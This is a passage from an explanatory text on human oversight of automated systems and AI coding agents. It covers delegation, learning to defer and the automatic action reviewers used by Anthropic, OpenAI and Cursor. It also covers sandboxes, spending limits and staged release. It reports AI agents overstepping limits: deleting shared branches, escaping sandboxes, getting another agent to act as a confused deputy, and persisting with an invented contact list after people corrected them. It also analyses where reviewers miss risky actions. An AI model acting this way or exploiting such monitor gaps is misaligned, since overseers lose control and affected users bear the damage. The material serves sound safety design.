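Miller and Parasuraman (2007) proposed that the operator should decide when to hand work over and how detailed the instructions should be. They took the idea from American football, where a coach calls a "play" by name and the team already knows the moves. An operator in charge of several robots might call a play for searching an area, mark the area on a map and forbid one street. The computer would choose the routes and assign the robots. The operator could also direct one robot by hand and leave the rest to the computer.

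Parasuraman, Miller and others tested the idea in 2005 with a simulated game of capture the flag, in which one person supervised up to eight robots against an opposing team. Participants who could combine plays with direct control generally did better than those restricted to one of them, particularly when the opponents' behaviour was hard to predict. But having the choice could increase their workload.

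Adaptive automation relieves the operator without a request, but may surprise them. Delegation makes surprises less likely because the operator starts every change, but it requires a decision from the operator, possibly at the busiest moment. Plays are also written only for familiar situations. In an unfamiliar one, the operator may have to direct each robot by hand, which nobody can do for eight robots at once.

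### Objections to the scale

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the ten levels have misled designers into thinking that more automation must mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes. A piano has little automation and much human control, and an airbag has the reverse. A digital camera has a lot of both, because it sets focus and exposure automatically while the photographer chooses the picture, sees a preview and can change any setting. Shneiderman thinks designers should aim for this combination in most products.

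A defender of the levels could reply that either the person or the machine must still prevail in each decision. For example, either the photographer or the camera sets the exposure. The levels describe who has authority over one decision, while Shneiderman's axes describe a whole product that divides many decisions between person and machine, so both can be right. The four-stage model already partly reflects his view, although it still places each stage on a scale from human to machine control.

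Shneiderman's argument is strongest where the user has time. A photographer can look at a bad picture and take another. The pilot in the earlier example has a button for cancelling the manoeuvre but can't use it within five seconds, so it gives them no real control. A designer who counts the buttons would overestimate how much control the operator has.

Another objection is that, in practice, control doesn't always pass back and forth. A driver and a steering system can turn the wheel at the same time, with the driver feeling the system's suggestions as a gentle force. Hornbæk and colleagues compare this to riding a horse, where the rider can leave the reins loose on a familiar path and tighten them when the horse goes wrong. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) argues both sides of whether this is better than handing the whole task over.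 It concludes that full handover works better in simple surroundings, such as an empty motorway, and shared steering works better in moderately complex ones.

Jamieson and Skraaning, whose study of nuclear control-room crews did not find the expected drawbacks of automation, also question models of levels and stages more broadly. These models treat the operator as someone who processes information, but what happens in a real plant probably depends on more than that, which may be why the models' predictions often fail there. The levels are still useful for describing what a machine does, but a designer shouldn't expect them to predict how well its operators will perform.

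### Leaving whole decisions to the better party

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that a person should not supervise a machine that is very reliable but still makes serious mistakes. They argued that people inevitably become complacent about such machines, and that neither training nor experience reliably prevents this. For high-stakes decisions, they would generally accept automation only if the machine is considerably better than a skilled person. If it isn't, they suggest dividing the decision into smaller parts until the machine meets that standard on one of them. The machine then decides that part alone, and people concentrate on the rest. They advise against routinely second-guessing the machine's part, since people's changes tend to introduce errors.

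They make an exception for an obviously unreliable tool, which can be safe to use because people won't trust it enough to stop thinking. This works only while the tool stays bad, because as it improves, users may start to rely on it before it deserves their trust.

The main example is a system that New Zealand's accident insurer, the ACC, planned to introduce in 2018. The ACC handles about 2 million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. A program trained on 12 million past claims would immediately accept simple new claims, such as one for a cut that needed stitches, and pass the rest to staff. Only staff could reject a claim or make any other decision that might go against a claimant.

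This could also improve the staff's work. About 80,000 claims a year, or 4%, end in rejection. If the program accepted 90% of all claims and never accepted one that should fail, staff would see 200,000 claims, of which 40% should be rejected. They would have a tenth as many claims to review, and those that should be rejected would be ten times as common. Any mistaken acceptances would cost the insurer money, but nobody would lose a payment they were owed.

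The argument is harder to apply when the machine's mistakes can kill, because even a long clean record may not prove it reliable enough. A machine can also be better overall and much worse in unusual cases, as in this invented example of 10,000 decisions:

| | Ordinary cases (9,800) | Unusual cases (200) | All errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine's errors | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Person's errors | 280 | 20 | 300 |

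Giving every decision to the machine would cut the errors from 300 to 100, but would quadruple the errors in unusual cases. Giving the machine the ordinary cases and the person the unusual ones would leave 40 errors. This division depends on recognising the unusual cases before deciding them, and a machine that could do so perfectly could already identify much of what makes them difficult.

### Whether adding a person improves the result

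Many experiments have measured how well people and AI perform a task separately and together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) does the same for experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

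The results are in units of *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of the typical spread in scores. A positive number means that the combination did better:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers included | 74 | 420 |
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

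People usually do better with AI than without it, but a person with AI usually does worse than whichever of the two is better alone. The second comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because the better of two measured scores may be higher partly by luck. This probably matters little in large experiments and more in small ones.

The averages in the 2024 analysis combine two opposite results. The person and AI together outperformed either alone when the person was better than the AI (*g* = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

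One research team tested the same AI set-up on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds in pictures, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. If the AI's mistakes were unrelated to people's, at least one of the two would be right about 88% of the time for the reviews and 95% for the birds. There was much to gain from combining the two in both tasks, but people could tell when to trust the AI only when identifying birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

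*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same data and found that human–AI combinations seemed to do better when people learned afterwards whether they had been right. AI explanations were associated with better results when people got this feedback and worse results when they didn't. This is discouraging for the supervision of agents, because people who approve a harmful command often never learn that it was harmful.

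Both analyses give some support to dividing the work instead of having both parties make the same decision. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show anything. The 2026 analysis found that experiments with some division of labour had better results on both comparisons. But these experiments may have differed in other ways, and only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects could be compared with the AI alone. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the figures for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step, which they describe as a sanity check.

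Neither analysis settles whether an AI system needs an operator, because average performance and safety can move in opposite directions. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. Ninety-nine of the errors cost $100 each and one costs $100,000, for a total of $109,900. A person who reviews the decisions introduces 50 extra $100 errors but has a 50% chance of catching the $100,000 one. Accuracy falls from 99% to about 98.5%, but the expected loss falls to $64,900. If the reviewer had only a 13.6% chance of catching that error, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, the expected loss would be $101,300, a saving of $8,600 before subtracting the cost of 10,000 reviews.

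Adding people may help less than expected. Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey reported in a 2010 review that people who share a monitoring task with others or with a machine tend to put in less effort than they would alone.

### How programmers divide the work with agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed account so far of how people share control with an agent outside a laboratory. As noted earlier, it found that experienced users of Claude Code approve everything automatically more often than new users but also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.

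These users moved from management by consent to management by exception. Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but it also mentions other explanations, such as experienced users attempting harder tasks that need more correction. New users have to change a setting before they can approve everything automatically, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people discovering the setting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but remained low.

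The most common reason for interrupting the agent, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Few of the listed reasons involve danger. Half of all turns end within about 45 seconds, so a programmer who wants to stop a bad command has to be watching closely.

The agent stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks became more complex. But people seem to be less involved in complex work. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, some form of human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. The true figures are probably lower, because the AI model that sorted the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. It classified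 0.8% of the actions as irreversible, or about 8,000 actions in the sample.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action an AI agent takes. The company sells these agents and would benefit if there were no such rule, but the evidence on approval fatigue also supports this conclusion.

A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at which decisions people keep. An AI model read about 400,000 sessions and listed the decisions in each. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each instruction set off about ten actions, so an experienced user who interrupts one turn in 11 would step in roughly once every 110 actions.

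The users arrived at something like delegation by plays without anyone designing it. They named the goal and let the agent choose the steps. This approach also seems to suit people who know their subject. Sessions by users whom the model rated as experts had about 12 actions per instruction, compared with five for novices, and succeeded more often.

But this division leaves many of the dangerous decisions with the agent. The agent that deleted its user's branches from a shared server had been given a reasonable goal but chose a destructive command. A programmer who made only the planning decisions could not have prevented it.

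## Automatic review that refers only some decisions to a person

Someone has to check the steps that an agent chooses for itself, such as deleting shared branches, but a programmer can't check every one carefully. With selective referral, a machine settles the routine decisions and refers the rest to a person. The agent itself may choose which decisions to refer, or an automatic reviewer may check each action and allow, block or refer it. Both arrangements depend on referring the right decisions.

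### When a machine should hand over a decision

The simplest rule uses only the machine's confidence. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces this rule to 1970 research that gave every referral the same fixed penalty. If the penalty for a referral is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the machine should decide alone only when it is at least 90% sure.

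This rule ignores how well the person would do. In learning to defer, engineers train a system on past cases that include the person's own decisions, so that it can estimate who is more likely to be right. Let *m* be the chance that the machine is right about a case, *e* the chance that the person is, and *c* the cost of asking, as a fraction of the cost of an error. The machine should refer the case when

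*e* − *c* > *m*.

With *m* at 70%, *e* at 80% and *c* at 5%, the machine should refer the case. If the person would be right only 50% of the time, the machine should decide, even though its answer is uncertain.

Mozannar and Sontag also show that it can be a mistake to train the machine first and add the referral rule afterwards. Suppose that a person gets all of 600 cases of type A right, but only 60% of 400 cases of type B. A simple model trained alone gets 70% of each type right. If it refers type A to the person and keeps type B, the two together get 600 + 280 = 880 cases right. A model trained to work with the person can trade accuracy on type A for accuracy on type B. If it gets 50% of type A and 95% of type B right, the total rises to 600 + 380 = 980, although the model tested alone would get only 68% of all cases right, compared with 70% for the first model.

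Both *e* and *c* change during a shift. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the cost of asking depend on how busy the people are, so the machine refers fewer cases when a queue has formed. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) makes the person's accuracy depend on the work they have already done, and sets a minimum and a maximum for the share of cases they receive. A minimum could keep the person in practice, though it may seem wasteful when the machine is better. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) raises Bainbridge's concern about lost practice for people who supervise software agents.

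The rule needs an estimate of *e* for each kind of case, which is hard to get for rare dangers. It can also mean that no one is asked. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, people stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the automatic reviewer did, so the rule would have referred almost none of those commands to them.

### Robots that ask for help

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) had robots ask a person whenever more than one action seemed plausible. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, the robot should ask which one. The robot's language model lists several possible actions and gives each a confidence score. It is hard to decide how high a score makes an action plausible, because language models can give high scores to wrong actions.

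The researchers set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. Suppose the target is 85%. Engineers collect 19 instructions for which they know the right action, and note the score that the model gave to that action each time. The three lowest scores are 0.08, 0.15 and 0.22. The engineers set the threshold at the third lowest, 0.22, and the robot then treats every action that scores at least this much as plausible:

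| Possible action | Score for "the bowl" | Score for "the plastic bowl" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| All other options together | 0.19 | 0.07 |

For "the bowl", two actions reach 0.22, so the robot asks. For "the plastic bowl", only one does, so the robot goes ahead.

The 85% comes from counting the positions a new score could take among the existing 19. There are 20, from below the lowest score to above the highest. If the new instruction comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right action is equally likely to land in any of them. Three of the 20 lie below 0.22, so the set of plausible actions will include the right one at least 17 times in 20. If the person always picks correctly from the set, the robot will choose the right action at least 85% of the time.

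This works even if the model's scores are poor, but the robot then has to ask for help more often. In a test with kitchen tasks, the robot's usual model needed help in 67% of cases, while another needed it in 86% to reach the same target. When a robot arm sorted toy food according to someone's preferences, it completed 74% of 50 trials, close to the target of 75%, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. The method guarantees a limit on errors but doesn't limit the number of requests, so it could easily overload a person in charge of several robots.

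The guarantee has other limits. It covers only the choice of action, and assumes that the robot perceives its surroundings correctly and can carry out the action it chooses. In the kitchen, 87% of the plans were right, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly, which tired people may not do. It also assumes that new instructions resemble the ones used to set the threshold, so it doesn't cover situations that nobody foresaw.

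Even when these assumptions hold, the 85% is an average over all cases, including those in which a person helped. If a robot asks for help in 60 cases out of 100 and fails in 15, all 15 failures could be among the 40 cases in which it acted alone, an error rate of 38%. The average also weights all failures equally, so a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as the wrong brand of drink.

### How Anthropic's automatic reviewer works

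The auto mode that Anthropic introduced for Claude Code in March 2026 sorts actions by the harm they could do before it judges any of them. An action takes one of three routes:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without a check. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode sets aside broad rules that would let any program run.
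2. The agent may edit files inside the project folder, because programmers can inspect and undo these changes with version control, which keeps earlier copies.
3. Everything else goes to the automatic reviewer. This includes shell commands, requests to websites and changes to files outside the project.

The reviewer works in two stages. First, a fast filter outputs only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the action again, this time reasoning through the case before deciding.

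More than 20 default rules describe what to block, such as deleting data irreversibly, switching off logging or changing something other people share. The reviewer must also decide whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't permit the agent to delete branches on a shared server.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and found that including both kinds of text made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. But if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, a reviewer without those results can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

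When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, a person has to step in. If the agent is running unattended, the program stops instead. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by November 2026.

This differs from learning to defer, because the system asks a person only after repeated blocks or when the agent chooses to ask. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Users know what they meant, so they could judge better than any model whether they had agreed. But the reviewer would have to detect that it was unsure before it could ask them, and Anthropic reports that it found no change to the instructions that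 fixed these misses without making the reviewer worse overall.

### What the error rates mean in practice

In Anthropic's March test, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of risky ones. The fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of the 10,000 ordinary actions, which came from Anthropic employees' real sessions, and the second stage cut the number wrongly flagged from about 850 to about 40. But the second stage also let through five or six more of the 52 risky actions, of which the fast filter alone had missed only 6.6%.

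To see what this trade means, suppose again that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 10,000 actions, the expected results are:

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless actions blocked | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Blocks that are justified | 1 in 92 | 1 in 6 |

The second stage prevents about 800 unnecessary blocks for each extra danger it lets through. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the danger, but people would soon turn off a reviewer that is wrong 91 times out of 92. OpenAI likewise says it accepts more misses in an automatic checker of finished code because people bypass a check that is slow or noisy.

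The miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate. Nine misses in 52 actions are consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. Estimating the rate to within three percentage points would take about 600 examples of overreach. Anthropic can collect real examples only when its agent attempts something dangerous and someone notices.

The rule of alerting a person after three blocks in a row rarely causes a false alarm. If each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, three blocks in a row would occur about once in 16 million sets of three actions. In practice, three blocks in a row probably mean that the agent keeps trying something the reviewer won't allow.

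But the rule also gives the agent three attempts. If each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would get through 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a reviewer that has blocked one version of an action will often block the next, and the agent has instructions not to work around a block.

### Comparing manual and automatic sessions

Tests on collected actions can't show how much harm occurs in everyday use. The comparison of flagged sessions mentioned earlier comes closer. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of automatic ones. Anthropic took the sessions from May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The two percentages count harm with a severity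 of at least 7, such as deleting rows from a live database. Automatic sessions also had a lower rate of harm at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode, so this was not a randomised experiment. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and the two modes may cause different kinds of session to be flagged. Suppose each mode produced 63 sessions with serious harm, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, perhaps because blocked attempts also looked suspicious. The rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the number of sessions with serious harm was the same.

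The grading may also have favoured automatic review. The reviewer's typical mistake is to conclude that the user consented to an action when they had not, and the model that graded the sessions had to make a similar judgment. If it made the same mistake, it would have recorded some of the reviewer's misses as actions the user had asked for. Anthropic could resolve many of these doubts by randomly assigning new users a starting mode and having people grade a sample of all sessions, flagged or not.

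### Similar designs from OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable reviewer. Most of the agent's commands run inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and networks they can reach, and only those that need to leave it go to the reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use within OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After the denials, the agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

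*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes the reviewer in Cursor, a code editor with its own agents. The reviewer can open files before deciding, so it can check what a script would do instead of judging only the command that starts it. The developers ran the same cases several times to see whether the verdicts changed. If the reviewer allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, they usually took this as a sign that the reviewer's instructions were unclear. Inconsistent verdicts might also be a good reason to refer a case to a person, though repeated runs would make each check slower.

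The three designs compare as follows:

| Agent | Runs without the reviewer | Share blocked | When a person has to answer |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Claude Code | Read-only tools, edits inside the project | 0.4% of harmless actions | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, or if the agent asks |
| Codex | Commands inside the sandbox | About 1% of reviewed actions | If the agent finds no safer way |
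| Cursor | Commands on an approved list or in the sandbox | About 4% of reviewed actions | If the agent still judges the action right after a block |

The percentages don't show which reviewer is best, because each one sees a different selection of actions. Cursor's referral rule, described in *Run Modes*, has the advantage that a person hears about a disagreement as soon as the agent insists. But the agent decides whether to insist, even though its judgment is in question. About 7% of chats in this mode include at least one interruption.

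### The reviewer as another unsupervised machine

An automatic reviewer makes thousands of decisions that nobody watches. If it wrongly allows an action, the programmer receives no request and may learn of the mistake only from the damage. If it referred every doubtful case, the programmer would again be overloaded with requests. The original dilemma therefore seems to apply to the reviewer as well, and adding a second reviewer to check the first would only create the same problem for the second.

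An extra level of review can still prevent harm. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer misses 17% of the dangerous ones, about 1 action in 5,900 is dangerous and gets through. The objection is that nobody can rely on the 17% figure.

Trębacz and colleagues reply that the reviewer has a narrower job than the agent. Developers train the agent to finish tasks, so it may treat a restriction as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether a single action should run, and a yes-or-no decision is also easier to test. Gomes and McPeak checked their reviewer against 6,122 labelled examples, mostly from ordinary work.

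But a job with only two possible answers can still be hard. A lift's door sensor has to recognise one kind of event, while an automatic reviewer has to work out what a command would do and what a person meant by an informal sentence. Working out what the person meant is as open-ended as the agent's own task, and mistakes in doing so caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined. The reply is much stronger for fixed prohibitions, because the reviewer doesn't have to judge whether the user consented. Anthropic's reviewer, for example, is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside service, even if the user asks for it.

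A reviewer helps most if its errors are independent of the agent's. On the Royal Majesty, the position alarm failed because it had come to rely on the same kind of estimate as the receiver it was checking. Two AI models could share a misunderstanding, especially if the same company trained both. They could also influence each other. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), on AI agents that make auditing judgments, warns that two agents reviewing each other may agree out of deference, while the record shows only that they agreed. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer, which reduces this risk because the reviewer has no argument to defer to.

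The measured miss rate already reflects some of the errors that agent and reviewer share, because the 52 test actions were real mistakes by the agent. This makes it more informative than results from invented cases, such as the test in which OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions. But people had noticed all 52 mistakes, either because an employee refused the action or because someone flagged it later. The test therefore omits any dangers that the agent, the reviewer and people all tend to overlook.

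Developers can test an automatic reviewer repeatedly on the same cases, which they can't do with a person who remembers them. But each result applies only to the versions of the reviewer and agent tested, so developers must test again when either changes. The results also depend on who decides which actions were dangerous. The three reviewers that Turan simulated agreed only moderately on what was risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

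People can look for unknown misses by checking a sample of the actions the reviewer allowed. Without this check, a system that learns from people's answers gets answers only for the cases it refers, a limit that *To Defer or Not to Defer?* includes in its model. But a purely random sample is inefficient. With the numbers above, a random sample of 1,000 allowed actions would have only about a 16% chance of including at least one missed danger.

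A human reviewer would do better to concentrate on actions that the fast filter flagged and the second stage cleared. In the example, this group contains about 810 of every 10,000 actions and one of the 1.7 missed dangers. A person who checked only this group would find missed dangers seven or eight times as often as with random sampling. The reviewer should also check some actions that the fast filter passed, because the remaining missed dangers are among them.

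Even in the better sample, only about 1 action in 780 would be dangerous, so the people checking the sample could start approving actions by habit. Reid and colleagues recommend inserting test faults here too, and setting a limit on each person's workload. When the work exceeds the limit, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more people.

Even with these replies, a reviewer with a miss rate of 17% is not safe enough for every decision. Reid and colleagues would still refer any irreversible or high-impact action to a person. Some users already do this. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts that Anthropic published, describes an engineer who checks every call by hand when working on live systems. Another customer set the reviewer not to approve messages to other people.

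A rule based on consequences doesn't depend on the reviewer detecting its own uncertainty, and it need not refer many actions to a person. Anthropic found that 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would refer roughly eight, few enough for a person to read each one properly. The system would still have to recognise which actions are irreversible, and a deletion inside an ordinary-looking script is easy to miss.

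## Containment, trial operation and later audit

If an automatic reviewer misses a deletion buried in a script, the damage depends on which files the script can reach, how fast it runs and whether anyone can restore what it deleted. Designers can control all three in advance, so these controls still work when nobody is paying attention.

### Automatic protection and safe states

A safe state is a condition, such as shut down or parked, that a machine can enter without causing harm. Automatic protection measures a few critical quantities and puts the machine into its safe state when one of them passes a limit. In good designs, a loss of power or signal also puts the machine into its safe state. On a train with air brakes, for example, compressed air in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes off. If a coupling breaks and the air escapes, the brakes come on automatically in every carriage.

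Protection needs its own sensors. At Texas City, a shutdown that relied on the faulty level transmitter would never have been triggered.

Some machines are still dangerous after they stop. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake set off the automatic shutdown of the three running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The chain reactions stopped as intended, but reactor fuel keeps giving off heat, at 6 or 7% of full power just after a shutdown and about 0.5% a day later. In a reactor that normally produces 2,400 megawatts of heat, 0.5% is 12 megawatts. To be safe, the reactors had to be cooled as well as shut down, and cooling needed power. Within an hour a tsunami flooded the emergency generators. The cooling then failed, and all three cores melted.

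An AI agent can have the same problem. If someone stops it halfway through moving a database to a new server, both copies may be unusable. The designer should therefore decide at which points in a task the agent can stop safely, and have it finish or reverse the current step before stopping.

### When many machines stop at once

A safe state for one machine can be harmful when many machines enter it together. On August 9, 2019, lightning struck a power line in England, and a wind farm and a gas power station lost output almost immediately. Protection systems responding to the disturbance also disconnected small generators around the country. Disconnecting one does no harm, but together they took roughly 500 megawatts from a grid with only about 1,000 in reserve. The frequency of the current fell, and automatic equipment cut off about a million customers to save the rest of the grid.

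The low frequency then triggered the protection on one family of commuter trains around London. About 60 trains stopped, and many could not move again until a technician reached them. One stopped train delays its own passengers and a few trains behind it, but dozens can block a whole network. Similarly, Waymo's cars waited at dark intersections during the San Francisco blackout.

Engineers have to ask what would happen if every machine of the same type stopped in the same minute, because they can't find this out by testing one machine, however thoroughly. One remedy is to let machines keep running through brief disturbances, and Britain has paid owners of small generators to make their protection less sensitive. The drawback is that a generator may now disconnect more slowly, or not at all, when it should.

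### Limits on speed, money and reach

Some machines have to keep working, so a designer limits how much harm they can do before someone steps in:

maximum loss = fastest possible rate of loss × time until someone stops the machine.

Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. A rule that stopped its trading after a $20 million loss would have taken effect after about two minutes, whatever the cause. To set such a limit, the designer needs to know how much the company can afford to lose, but doesn't need to foresee the fault.

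Stock exchanges use similar limits for the whole market. In the United States, share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% it ends for the day. The first limit halted trading on four days in March 2020, which gave people time to check prices and correct errors.

People may change their behaviour if they know a limit is near. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On January 7, the market fell 5% soon after opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% within a minute or two, probably because traders rushed to sell before they were locked in. The trading day had lasted less than half an hour, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

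Limits on an AI agent have to cover any sub-agents it starts. If each agent may spend $200 a day and one starts 50 sub-agents, together they can spend $10,200 a day. Reid and colleagues recommend caps on the number of sub-agents, on how often they call other services and on the resources they use. They also describe sub-agents that keep running unnoticed after someone stops the agent that started them. A shutdown signal should therefore pass down to every sub-agent, and each one should have a time limit in case the signal never arrives.

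### Actions that can be undone

An undo function reduces the loss from a missed danger. If losing a folder for good would cost $10,000 but restoring it takes $50 of someone's time, an undo function makes the loss that a request for approval might prevent 200 times smaller. The agent can then delete the folder without asking, which leaves the operator more attention for irreversible actions.

The usual way to make an action reversible is to keep the earlier version, and another is to delay the action. Gmail's undo button works by holding a message for up to 30 seconds before sending it, because nobody can recall an email once it has been sent. A longer delay gives people more chance to notice a mistake but makes the machine slower.

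Backups can also have faults that no one notices. On January 31, 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted files from the live database, thinking he was on another server. GitLab had five ways of backing up or copying its data, and none of them worked as intended. The company recovered most of the database only because the engineer had happened to make a copy about six hours earlier. A company can't count an action as reversible until someone has restored the data from a backup, and it has to repeat that test regularly.

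Undoing an action also doesn't reverse what others have done because of it. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, one agent invented a contact list of 93 people, and another created an empty file with the list's name. The agents that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Deleting the file would have taken a second, but references to the list would have remained in the agents' stored memories.

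### Isolated environments for AI agents

In a sandbox, an agent can work on a copy of the files, so if it runs a command that deletes everything, only the copy is lost. Software outside the agent's control blocks network connections except to listed addresses, and the agent receives no passwords it doesn't need. A person or a set of tests checks the finished changes before they go into the real project.

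Isolation can cover most of an agent's work, as it did in OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions. But the remaining actions needed something outside the sandbox, and any opening made for them could also let the agent escape. Sandbox software can also have faults, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when its agents escaped environments that should have been isolated. Agents that are good at finding security flaws need the strongest isolation, but they are also the most likely to defeat it.

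Keeping information from an agent is more reliable than telling the agent to keep it secret. Reid and colleagues cite research in which agents that summarised meetings for several parties leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite explicit instructions not to. A designer can instead give the agent placeholders. The agent might write "send invoice 17 to customer 17", and a separate program would check that this is allowed and then fill in the name and address, which the agent never receives and so can't leak. Placeholders don't help if the task requires the agent to read the private information.

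An isolated agent may also get around its limits by asking another agent for help. For example, an agent that can't delete a database asks one that can, and the second agent treats the request as a legitimate instruction. Security engineers call the second agent a confused deputy. To prevent this, Reid and colleagues want each agent to pass on only the permissions the next one needs, and they want the system to check authority again at every sensitive action.

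### Running a new system without authority

A sandbox limits the harm from a fault, but people also want to find the fault before the machine can do any. In parallel running, a new system receives the same information as the existing one and records what it would do, while the existing system or a person stays in charge. Tesla announced in 2016 that its new cars would run their driving software this way, in what it called shadow mode. Engineers could then look for cases where the software would have braked and the driver did not, or the reverse.

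Reviewers can find errors faster by reading the cases where the new system and the old one disagree. Suppose the new system makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 10 are wrong, and disagrees with the old system on 200. If 9 of the 10 wrong decisions are among those 200, a reviewer who reads only the disagreements finds an error in about 1 case in 22, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a random selection. Both systems make the remaining error, so comparing them will never reveal it.

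Parallel running is less useful when each decision affects the next. If a new controller would have opened a valve and the operator leaves it shut, the level in the tower rises, and the controller's next recommendation responds to a situation it would not have created. Nearly everything an AI agent does is part of such a series of decisions, so its developers need to test it in a realistic copy of the environment, where its actions have effects.

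The trial also can't show how well people will supervise the system later. During parallel running, they still do the whole job themselves, so their skills stay fresh and they know the current state of the process. Complacency and loss of skill develop only after the new system takes over.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the new system gets real authority over a small share of the work, and that share grows only while results stay within set limits. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of those computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company now releases such updates in stages.

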